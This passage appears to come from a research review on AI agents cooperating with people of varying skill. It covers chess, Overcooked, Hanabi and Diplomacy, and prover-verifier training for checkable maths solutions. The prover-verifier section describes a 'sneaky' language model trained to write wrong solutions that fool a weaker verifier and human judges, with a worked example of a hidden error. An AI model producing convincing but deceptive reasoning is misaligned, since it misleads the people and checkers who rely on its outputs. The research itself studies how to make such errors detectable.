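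Later work has improved the models of human play that such agents depend on. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that predicts moves at least as well as earlier models at every skill level. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 per cent improvement over Maia with a method that models how players think. Better predictions should help an agent avoid positions that a particular person mishandles, but the agent would still need testing with people.

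### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A strong partner may also hand over a written argument instead of a position. When a language model solves a problem for someone who couldn't have solved it, that person has to decide whether to trust the solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning "legible" when it is clear and easy to check. This sense differs from that of legible motion, which reveals a goal early.

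OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through each question several times and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions.

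The remedy was to train the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover practises two roles by trial and error. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it tries to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

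Both models then return to their original state, and the next round begins with the new solutions added to the verifier's examples. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next.

The reward depends first on convincing the verifier. The researchers compare the verifier's score for each solution with the average for several attempts at the same problem. A solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 points if it suits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) and loses 0.8 if it doesn't. Any solution that isn't above average loses 1 point. When the researchers gave a prover no role and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy could fall below 20 per cent because it had learned to write persuasive wrong answers.

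One problem shows how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 and then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is right, but a reader has to go back to the question to notice that the 5 does not belong in the first step.

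Training worked when the prover's original training had used about 60 to 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. When the ratio was 10,000, the verifier was too weak to guide the prover. One solution from that run contained paragraphs of stock phrases about "useful notations" and gave a father's age as 385 dollars. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though poor training settings might also explain both failures.

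### What people gained and what it cost

In the main test with people, 75 judges made 15,983 judgements with the same 45-second limit. The judges saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so they could not do better just because the prover was right more often. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well with its solutions as with those from the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

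The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot, ten judges became worse at spotting them over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their results. If the finding is right, the same training that makes good solutions easier to check also produces a model that is good at hiding errors, and a developer would have to keep that model away from users.

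Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Their helpful prover improved about half as much as a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover solved 60 per cent of problems and the correctness-only model solved 80 per cent. The true loss may be smaller, because the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

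### Avoiding the accuracy cost

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the text that justifies it. Kim and Lee put this into practice by training a solver to get correct answers and then stopping its training. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost points for making the solution convincing.

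On a test of school maths, the solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9 per cent. A prover that had to solve and explain at once, as in the earlier method, got 22.3 per cent. Some of this difference may be because that prover couldn't reason before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee also used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Even when a translation shows that an answer is right, the solver may have found the answer in a completely different way.

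Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made a model's reasoning easier to continue without losing accuracy, using a method very close to the tag-team game. They cut off the reasoning at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length and had a smaller model finish the problem. The first model earned 1 point if the smaller one reached the right answer and 0.1 if it reached the right answer itself. Accuracy was higher than with training for correct answers alone, rising from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent on a set of competition problems, from 89.4 to 92.0 on school maths and from 11.6 to 14.8 on a harder competition.

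A weaker model is more likely to finish the task if the reasoning so far is sound, so the reward also encouraged the stronger model to get its early steps right. This may be why the stronger model lost no accuracy. No model was trained to mislead the weaker one, so the training gives no assurance that the weaker model would notice a mistake.

Without such training, high accuracy and clear reasoning often don't go together. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer parts of the reasoning of 12 open-weight models and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh on this measure. Across the 12 models, accuracy was weakly negatively correlated with usefulness to the small models (rank correlation −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking,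 which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first in usefulness, so a capable model can also be easy to follow. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, which helped the small models but might tire a person.

Reasoning that was easy to continue was often easy to check too. In maths, small models were better at identifying faulty reasoning from models whose reasoning helped them. Roytburg and colleagues found that this link disappeared on graduate-level science questions once they controlled for length. Clear steps may not help a checker who doesn't know the underlying facts.

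### From small models to people

Training with a small verifier is useful for human partners only if the same things are easy for people and small models. The best evidence that they are comes from Kirchner and colleagues' human judges, but it covers only one set of fairly standard school problems. The studies by Kim and Lee and by Roytburg and colleagues did not include human readers.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a case in which people and models benefited from different texts. They trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about the timing of events. Three of the four learned most from the unedited reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes at length before it answers. They then asked 100 people to rate the texts, 25 for each kind. People found R1's reasoning the most tiring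 to read and gave it an average of about 3.4 out of 5 for clarity and related qualities, while summaries and other alternatives mostly scored between 4.2 and 4.9. They rated short texts that a program had built from the relevant facts as the clearest, but these were among the worst for training.

This result does not contradict Kirchner and colleagues, because learning from a text is different from checking it. Long reasoning full of false starts may teach a model habits that a reader has no use for. The raters also scored how clear the texts seemed, whereas Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people judged texts correctly. Still, the result shows that researchers can't assume a text is good for people just because it is good for a small model.

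People also have limited attention, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this limit in a mathematical model. The person asks the language model for details, checks them one at a time and accepts its claim after enough successful checks, without reading the whole argument. For example, someone reviewing a conference timetable might pick a few speakers at random and look for clashes. Random choice keeps the language model from preparing only the parts that the person will check.

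Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and the person wrongly rejects a true claim in 2 per cent of checks. After five checks, a false claim has about a 3 per cent chance of having passed them all, and a true claim has a 90 per cent chance. After ten, the chances are 0.1 and 82 per cent. More checks catch more false claims but also give the person more opportunities to reject a true one by mistake, and a tired person makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks are more reliable than one large check that takes the same effort. Their simulations used language models as the checkers, so experiments with people are still needed to measure human error rates.

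### Playing on and checking

In chess, a partner can follow a move if they can play well from the resulting position, even if they don't understand why the engine chose it. A reader can follow a written solution if they can accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, even if they couldn't have finished it themselves. The sneaky role is necessary in the written case because a reader can feel sure and be mistaken, whereas a chess partner who gets into trouble makes weak moves that lose games for the team and lower the agent's score.

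Both methods depend on a substitute that makes the same mistakes as the person. Maia learned from millions of records of human moves, so chess agents have a detailed model of human error. Hamade and colleagues did not test their agents with people. Kirchner and colleagues did test theirs, but their verifier's mistakes are those of a small neural network. It has no 45-second limit and doesn't get tired, and a prover may learn to satisfy it with phrases that a person would find absurd. Researchers could bring it closer to human readers by training it on records of which flawed solutions people accepted.

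## Training with partners of different abilities

An agent that trains with one stand-in for the human, such as a single version of Maia, learns to handle one pattern of mistakes. To prepare it for other patterns, designers usually train it with a population of partners who differ in habits, skill or both. They first build the population and freeze it, so that the partners stop learning, and then train one agent to do well on average across it. Simmons and colleagues used this method with partners limited by reaction time.

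Suppose the population contains K partners, π₁ to π_K, and the agent meets partner k with probability w_k. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

w₁ · J(π, π₁) + w₂ · J(π, π₂) + … + w_K · J(π, π_K).

In the simplest version, all the probabilities are equal. The result is a best response to the population. Since the partners are frozen, the agent has to do all the adapting.

### How the mix decides what the agent learns

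Suppose a cook can rely on its partner for half the work, which yields 100 points with an expert but only 10 with a beginner. It can also do everything itself, for 60 points with either. Or it can watch the partner for a while and then choose, which costs 5 points. If a share *s* of the population are beginners, the average scores are

Rely on the partner: 100 − 90*s*

Work alone: 60

Watch first: 95(1 − *s*) + 55*s* = 95 − 40*s*.

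When fewer than 10 per cent of partners are beginners, the agent scores highest by relying on every partner. Between 10 and 87.5 per cent, it does best by watching each partner before deciding whether to rely on them, and above 87.5 per cent by always working alone. The kitchen and the two kinds of partner are the same throughout, so whether the agent learns to tell beginners from experts depends on the proportion of each in training. An agent that treats every new partner as an expert may be doing what its training rewarded.

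Two projects in the cooking game Overcooked shaped this approach. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a single partner that imitated people. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, divided the recordings in two, and trained one imitator on each half. The agent practised with the first imitator and was tested with the second, called the human proxy. It scored far more with the proxy than agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play) did. It also outscored those agents with real people in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin.

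Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the test proxy to estimate the highest score any partner could reach with it. This estimate was lower than the score two self-play agents reached together, because the proxy made mistakes.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cooperative agent without using recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, begins with 32 agents that train separately by self-play. The researchers saved three copies of each: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and one from the end. The final agent then trained with these copies as partners. Separate training gives the partners different habits, and the earlier copies provide less skilled partners without extra training. The table shows how many soups the final agent and its partner delivered per game,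 with and without the earlier copies among its training partners.

| Test partner | All three copies | Fully trained copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with less skilled partners helped even when the test partners were skilled. In a trial with 114 people, the agent trained with all three copies delivered more soups than each of the other agents, and people preferred it to each of them. One reason may be that people often stood still. Fully trained agents rarely do this, so an agent trained only with them is unprepared for it.

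Copies of a network saved partway through training cover a range of scores, but nothing in the method makes their mistakes resemble a human beginner's. This difference can matter even between partners of similar strength. The chess agents designed for Maia did badly with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, because its mistakes were different.

### Making difficult partners more common

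More recent methods choose more deliberately which partners an agent trains with and how often. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different kinds of partner, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and then to write a program for each. The agent trained more often with partners it did badly with.

The researchers tested the PopGen agent with hand-scripted partners and recorded its score with the hardest one. In Overcooked, this score averaged 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for the best rival and 0 for Fictitious Co-Play. Fictitious Co-Play agents put almost no onions in the pots, so they probably depended on their partners to do it. The PopGen agent divided its work almost evenly between filling pots, starting them, scooping soup and serving. But its score varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 44.6 points),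 and the tests included no human partners.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, went further and kept shifting the mix of training partners towards those with whom the agent scored lowest. In two kitchens, this agent averaged 196 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 151 for an agent trained with an equal mix. With the most difficult unfamiliar partner, it scored 66 and the other agent scored 34.

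The shifting mix also led to a higher average across the training partners than the equal mix, 267 compared with 210. This is surprising because training with an equal mix directly optimises this average. So at least part of the benefit must come from practising in a more productive order, or from some other help with learning, rather than from a better objective.

Concentrating on the worst partners can lower an agent's average score, as happened in a smaller experiment with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. The agent's worst partner always defected, so the training mix ended up containing only that partner. The agent learned to defect most of the time and never learned how to respond to a partner who cooperated. It averaged 7.7 points across all nine training partners, compared with 8.5 for an equal mix. An agent that practises almost entirely with very weak human proxies might likewise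 learn to do everything itself and ignore a capable person's help.

### Partners who know only some conventions

An agent trained with a population of fixed partners learns to follow. It finds out what its partner does and goes along with it, even if the partner could have switched to something better. For *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues added partners that can adapt, but only within limits. Like NestRL, the method trains agents one level at a time.

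Level 0 consists of fixed partners. The researchers trained 30 or 40 agents separately by self-play, paired every agent with every other, and treated each group of agents that scored similarly with the same partners as one convention. Self-play finds some conventions more easily than others, so those conventions are overrepresented among the agents. In a test with four equally good conventions, the researchers corrected this by picking a convention at random and then an agent that follows it. Training with partners picked this way raised scores by up to 40 per cent when the test partners were equally likely to follow any of the four.

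Level 1 consists of followers. Each trains with agents from at least two of the conventions but never all of them, so it learns to switch among those conventions. The most valuable convention it has learned limits the score any partner can get with it. A follower that has learned conventions worth 3 and 5 points cannot help a partner use one worth 8. In the October 2026 version of the method, the researchers choose each follower's conventions at random. In a version from April, Sriraman and colleagues set this limit directly by training each follower only with agents whose self-play scores stayed below a certain level.

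At level 2, the final agent trains with both the fixed partners and the followers. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to find out by interacting with it.

Suppose that an evening together at Fabio's is now worth 2 points, while one at Luigi's is still worth 1. The agent and its partner have met at Luigi's on the first of ten evenings. If they stay there, they earn 10 points. The agent can instead go to Fabio's on the next two evenings to see whether the partner comes too. A follower, who goes wherever the agent was the evening before, joins the agent there on the third evening, and the pair earns 1 + 0 + 8 × 2 = 17. If the partner only ever goes to Luigi's, the agent returns there on the fourth evening, and the pair earns 1 + 0 + 0 + 7 = 8.

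Trying Fabio's is worthwhile if more than two in nine partners are followers. A population of fixed partners has no followers, so training never rewards trying it.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a matching game, two agents must choose the same one of eight actions, 20 times in a row. In a rendezvous task, they must meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five methods, but only one agent can hold it at a time and changing tools is slow. The table shows coordination efficiency (the share of attainable points a team earned) when every convention had a different value. "Best rival" is the highest score among seven other agents. The ConventionPlay figures are for the version that generally did better.

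| Task | Test partners | Best rival | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 95% | 86% |
| | Trained followers | 64% | 81% |
| | Hand-written followers | 49% | 51% |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 88% | 97% |
| | Trained followers | 75% | 91% |
| | Hand-written followers | 63% | 78% |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 61% | 63% |
| | Trained followers | 18% | 67% |
| | Hand-written followers | 29% | 68% |

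Probing explains both the ConventionPlay agent's loss with fixed partners in the matching game and its gains with followers. When a fixed partner used the least valuable convention, most rivals adopted it after one to three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent kept trying other actions for three to six rounds. In Task-Relay, the rivals often got stuck because each partner waited for the other to commit.

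The trained followers came from the same procedure as the agent's practice partners, so the hand-written followers are a harder test. With the hand-written followers, the advantage almost disappeared in the matching game but remained large in the other two tasks.

These followers are less capable only in that they know fewer conventions. They respond to a probe almost at once and reliably carry out the conventions they know. A person might not notice the probe, or might take it for a mistake and wait for the agent to correct it. The experiments involved no people and used at most eight conventions, and the researchers specified how many the method should look for. How well the method would work with many overlapping conventions is unknown.

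### New kitchens as well as new partners

Most agents in Overcooked studies train and play in the same kitchen, whereas a household robot would meet both a new person and a new room. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains partners by self-play in a large range of computer-generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late copies of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The final agent then trains with these frozen partners, also in many kitchens. It maximises

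the average of J_m(π, π_k) over kitchens m and partners k − λ · (prediction error),

where J_m is the return in kitchen m and λ sets how much prediction matters. At every step, the agent has to predict what the kitchen will look like next, given its own action. If its partner is holding an onion next to a pot, a correct prediction requires it to anticipate whether the partner will drop the onion in. The agent therefore has a reason to keep track of how the partner behaves, although nobody tells it how skilled the partner is.

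The researchers first used a simple task in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play in varied surroundings coped with new goal positions. When their partners were also unfamiliar, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with the new method, which suggests that varied surroundings alone had not stopped them from forming habits that new partners did not share.

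In Overcooked, the new agents outscored all the rivals on average in five standard kitchens when each agent played with partners trained in separate runs of the same method. The new agents had never seen these kitchens, while most of the rivals had trained in them. The agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 other kitchens that none of the agents had seen.

Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people online. Each person played in one of two kitchens, assigned at random, and had a 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. In one kitchen, the cooks have to move around a narrow ring without blocking each other. In the other, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it. Across the two kitchens, teams with the new agent scored significantly more than teams with any of the other five. People also rated it better at adapting to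 them, less frustrating and less often in their way.

The trial compared whole methods, so it can't show which part of the method helped people. Removing the prediction task lowered scores, but the researchers tested this only with programs playing together. More varied training partners probably don't explain the benefit. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, this method's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for the rival method with the most varied partners. The main comparison also averages over all players, so it doesn't show whether beginners benefited as much as experienced players.

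### Signs that the agent infers skill

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* criticises population methods because they teach an agent how to act but don't give it an explicit model of its partner's abilities that it could reuse in another task. The agent may still form a rough estimate of its partner without being trained to. To test this, Zhang and colleagues recorded the agent's internal state (the numbers that summarise the game so far) and trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy.

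The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The same method found no such information in the internal state of an agent that had trained by self-play in varied kitchens. In games with people, the players it classed as late copies reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The classes matched reported experience only loosely, and reported experience is only a rough guide to skill.

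A classifier can find information that an agent never uses, so the researchers also checked whether the agent acted differently with different partners. In one situation, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to walk to the upper pot and add the last onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five standard kitchens, the agent's actions in the same situation depended on the partner's stage of training more than chance would explain.

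This is the "watch first" behaviour from the example with experts and beginners. The agent learned it by training with partners whose skill ranged from poor to good. It was rewarded for the team's score, with no separate reward for judging a partner's skill.

### Better teamwork is not a test of choice

In all of these experiments, the researchers or a random draw decided who played with whom. The agents learned to earn more with weak partners, but they never had the option of leaving one. Higher returns with weak partners also don't necessarily lead an agent to choose them. Suppose that training raises an agent's score from 50 to 80 points with another AI and from 30 to 54 with a person. The score with the person has risen by 80 per cent, but the gap between the two scores has grown from 20 points to 26. The argument that agents come to prefer strong partners assumes that they pick the partner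 with the highest return, and such an agent would still pick the AI.

Coordination efficiency gives a different comparison. If the most anyone could earn is 100 points with the AI and 60 with the person, then

efficiency with the AI = 80 / 100 = 0.8

efficiency with the person = 54 / 60 = 0.9.

The agent makes better use of the person's abilities than of the AI's. It scores 54 points with the person, 6 short of what that pair could score, and 80 with the AI, 20 short. A designer therefore has more to gain from practice with AI partners. For whoever wants the soup, 80 points are still worth more than 54. But if the designer rewards the agent for efficiency (the share of possible points it earns) and lets it choose its partner, it will choose the person.

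### Assigning the partners

The simplest way to stop an agent from avoiding weak partners is to assign its partners instead of letting it choose them. All the training methods above already do this, but none of the experiments tests whether it corrects a preference for stronger partners.

The objection is that assignment controls who works with whom but not how much attention each partner gets. An office agent assigned to one person and three programs could still answer the programs first if that earned more points per hour. A fixed rule that every task must include a person can also waste people's time, because some will supervise work to which they add nothing.

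### Scoring against what is attainable

A designer can reward the agent for how close it comes to the best possible score with each partner. There are two ways to calculate this, and they affect training differently. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the agent's score from the best possible one and calls the difference cooperative regret. The paper points out that, with a fixed set of partners in fixed proportions, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. The best possible score with each partner does not depend on the agent, so subtracting from it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

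Dividing does change the ranking. If J*_k is the best attainable score with partner k, average efficiency is the sum of

(w_k / J*_k) · J(π, π_k),

so each partner's weight grows as the attainable score falls. With the same two partners as before, a point earned with the person counts as 1/60 and a point earned with the AI as 1/100. Suppose the agent meets both equally often and can learn one of two ways to play.

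| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Points with the AI (100 attainable) | 100 | 80 |
| Points with the person (60 attainable) | 30 | 48 |
| Average points | 65 | 64 |
| Average regret | 15 | 16 |
| Average efficiency | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Largest regret with either partner | 30 | 20 |

Average points and average regret both favour style A, which suits the AI. Efficiency favours style B. So does minimising the largest regret, because that depends only on the partner with whom the agent falls furthest short.

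Researchers have tried the largest-regret rule with simulated partners. ROTATE alternates between creating partners with whom the agent has high regret and training the agent to reduce that regret. Its agents had the highest average scores with unfamiliar partners in five of six tasks, after adjusting for what was attainable. Villin and colleagues' regret-based agent averaged 172 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 151 for an equal mix and 196 for the version that used raw scores. Sriraman and colleagues trained their agents on ordinary returns and used efficiency only to evaluate them. None of these projects used regret or efficiency to choose between a human and an AI partner.

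The main objection is that nobody knows the best attainable score, so designers have to estimate it by training another agent for each partner. Villin and colleagues' estimates may have been too rough for regret to work well. Wang and colleagues raised their estimates whenever an agent scored higher. Estimating is even harder with people, because they can't play enough games. If a designer believed that only 50 points were attainable with the person, the agent's score of 54 would exceed the supposed maximum.

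An agent that could choose its partners by efficiency would also have odd incentives. It could reach perfect efficiency by choosing a partner with whom only 2 points are attainable and earning both. Helping a partner improve might even lower its efficiency. Suppose the partner learns enough to raise the attainable score from 60 to 80, and the pair's actual score rises from 54 to 68. They earn 14 more points, but their efficiency falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

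Regret can also cause problems in training, because a partner can produce high regret by working well with one particular teammate and ruining the game for everyone else. In a small game with a "sabotage" move that ends play at a loss, partners created only to maximise regret almost always chose this move in over a third of all situations. ROTATE prevents this by also rewarding new partners for how much a good teammate could score with them. Excluding saboteurs makes sense because they teach the agent little, but the method is meant for competent partners, and too high a standard of competence would also exclude human beginners.

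### Counting the person's own benefit

The team's score leaves out much of what a person may get from working with an agent, such as learning the job or being spared a tedious task. A designer could add this to the reward:

team's points + *b* · (what the person gains compared with not having the agent's help),

where *b* is the weight given to the person's gain. Suppose that gain is worth 30 points. With *b* = 1, working with the person counts as 54 + 30 = 84, more than the 80 from working with the AI. With *b* = 0.8, it counts as 78, and the AI is the better choice again.

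This proposal is still only an argument, since none of the methods described here trains an agent with such a term. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that Fictitious Co-Play does not guarantee that an agent serves its partner's preferences or welfare. They suggest using people's stated preferences to adjust agents, or to filter out bad ones, before release.

The example also shows the weakness of the idea, because the choice of partner depends on a number that somebody has to pick. The person's gain is also hard to measure. Ratings after a game are easy to collect, but an agent rewarded for good ratings may learn to please people instead of helping them. A later test of what the person can do alone would be harder to inflate, though it would not measure the benefit of being spared the work.

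## Keeping to conventions that people already share

A varied population prepares an agent for many possible partners, but people use only a small fraction of the possible conventions. Nearly all drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road, and an agent that knows which side doesn't have to learn it from each driver. People also don't have to spend rounds learning a convention they already know.

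An agent can pick up existing conventions from records of what people do, or from a written description.

### Rewarding results and penalising unusual play

The simplest way to use records is to train a policy to predict what a person would do next. Such an imitation repeats people's mistakes, and in games that need planning it tends to play worse than the strong players it copies. Human-regularised learning therefore uses the imitation only as an anchor. The agent earns points for results and loses some for straying from human play. For a single decision, it chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

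Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a)).

Here Q(a) is the score the agent expects after action *a*, τ(a) is the probability that the imitation would take that action, and the sums run over all possible actions. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent acts exactly like the imitation and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. λ sets how much weight the divergence gets.

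*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. At the best mix of actions, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so Q(a) − λ · log(π(a) / τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

The agent multiplies the human-like probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. When λ is small, the choice depends mostly on value, and increasing λ flattens the factor so that the agent stays closer to human play.

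Suppose an agent playing Hanabi can discard its oldest card, give an ordinary hint, or give a hint that has a special meaning only in its private code. It has estimated the final score for each option by playing with a copy of itself, which knows the code.

| | Discard | Ordinary hint | Private-code hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people do this | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Estimated final score | 20 | 21 | 22 |
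| Agent's probability, strong setting (λ = 5) | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Agent's probability, moderate setting (λ = 1) | 35% | 61% | 4% |
| Agent's probability, weak setting (λ = 0.2) | 0% | 21% | 79% |

In fully cooperative games, agents often take the most probable action instead of sampling from their action probabilities. This agent would then discard at the strong setting, give the ordinary hint at the moderate one and use its code at the weak one. If a human partner misread the code and the pair ended with 15 points, the scores at the three settings would be 20, 21 and 15. The ordinary hint is the most probable action for any λ between about 0.27 and 2.3, so a designer has some room for error but still has to tune the setting.

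The formula preserves human habits that lose only a point, but makes mistakes that lose the game much less likely. If discarding would lose the game and score 0, even the strong setting would cut the probability of a discard from 60 to about 2 per cent.

### From traffic to Diplomacy

An early version of the idea needed very little data. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents by self-play, with an extra reward for matching a few observed actions from the group they would join. In one game, ten agents drive around a grid, gaining a point for reaching a goal and losing five for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two for each member of the group, were enough for a newcomer to learn the group's side. A newcomer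 trained only to imitate those 20 actions did not become a competent driver.

A few observations are enough because the agent learns to drive through self-play, and the observations only influence which of the possible conventions it settles on. In the pet game, chance settled what the light bulb would mean, but a few examples of an existing group's code could have settled it instead. This relies on the group already having a stable convention, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

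In a second game, a speaker uses any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark (20 × 19 × 18). The speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone, since it only needs to know the symbol for each of the three landmarks, but imitation was not enough for the listener, which also has to navigate.

The third game shows that observations can also lead to a better convention than self-play would find. Two players can each gather plants for 1 point, or get 5 points each by reaching a stag at the same moment. Early in training, a player who goes for the stag usually arrives alone and gets nothing, and no pair trained by self-play learned to hunt. Agents often learned to hunt when they were given a moderate number of observations of hunters. However, Lerer and Peysakhovich took all their observations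 from trained agents, so the groups they observed were more consistent than groups of people would be.

Results in the board game Diplomacy strengthened the case for using human data. Seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. Units can support another player's units, so it is hard to win without cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game, each kind of agent had learned to play with its own kind. One DORA agent among agents built from human data did no better than average, and one of those agents lost by a wide margin at a table of DORA agents.

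Around the same time, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that staying close to human play need not make an agent weaker. The researchers added a search through future moves to Maia, the chess network that imitates people, and penalised the search for departing from Maia's choices. Without search, the version of Maia for players rated 1900 predicted 53.2 per cent of their moves. Search with a moderate penalty raised this to 54.3 per cent, while the weakest penalty lowered it to 52.4. The same approach worked in Go. With some settings, the agent won more than 90 per cent of games against the imitation network alone and also predicted people's moves better, probably because strong players look ahead too.

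*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then built the penalty into self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some sticking closely to human habits and others playing more for value. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, in effect looking for a good response to human-like play.

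The researchers held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3 per cent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent, a best response to plain imitation averaged 23 per cent, and DORA averaged 13 per cent. Each agent played only 50 games, so the lead over the best response is uncertain, but DORA's weakness among people is clear. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. A high score in Diplomacy comes partly from outplaying people, so it is weaker evidence about partnership than a score in a fully cooperative game.

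Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which self-play starts from an imitation of people and continues without a penalty. Despite this start, the agents drifted away from human play as training went on.

### Hanabi partners and replayed drivers

Hanabi is a more direct test of the method because both players want the same thing. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a model to imitate the play in about 240,000 online games. They then simulated players of different skill by running searches with different values of λ, since a weaker penalty gives a stronger player who still follows human habits. Next, they trained an agent to respond well to all of these players, again with a penalty for straying from the imitation model. During games, the agent also searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes in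 situations that its training had not covered.

The researchers recruited 56 people, who each played one game with this agent, one with a best response to plain imitation, and one with a human expert they didn't know. These average scores leave out the separate results for two newcomers.

| Who played | With a human expert | With a best response to imitation | With the human-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
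| All 56 people | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The two agents did about equally well overall. More surprisingly, the human experts did very well with one another but apparently badly with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts find each other predictable because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Beginners don't know these conventions, and the programs had learned from a wider range of players. The groups are small, though, with standard errors above two points in most cells.

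In a second trial, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points and got a perfect score in 32 per cent of games with the human-regularised agent, compared with 21.2 points and 23 per cent with the other. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance, so it remains uncertain whether the penalty itself helps in Hanabi. The trials give stronger evidence that using human data helps.

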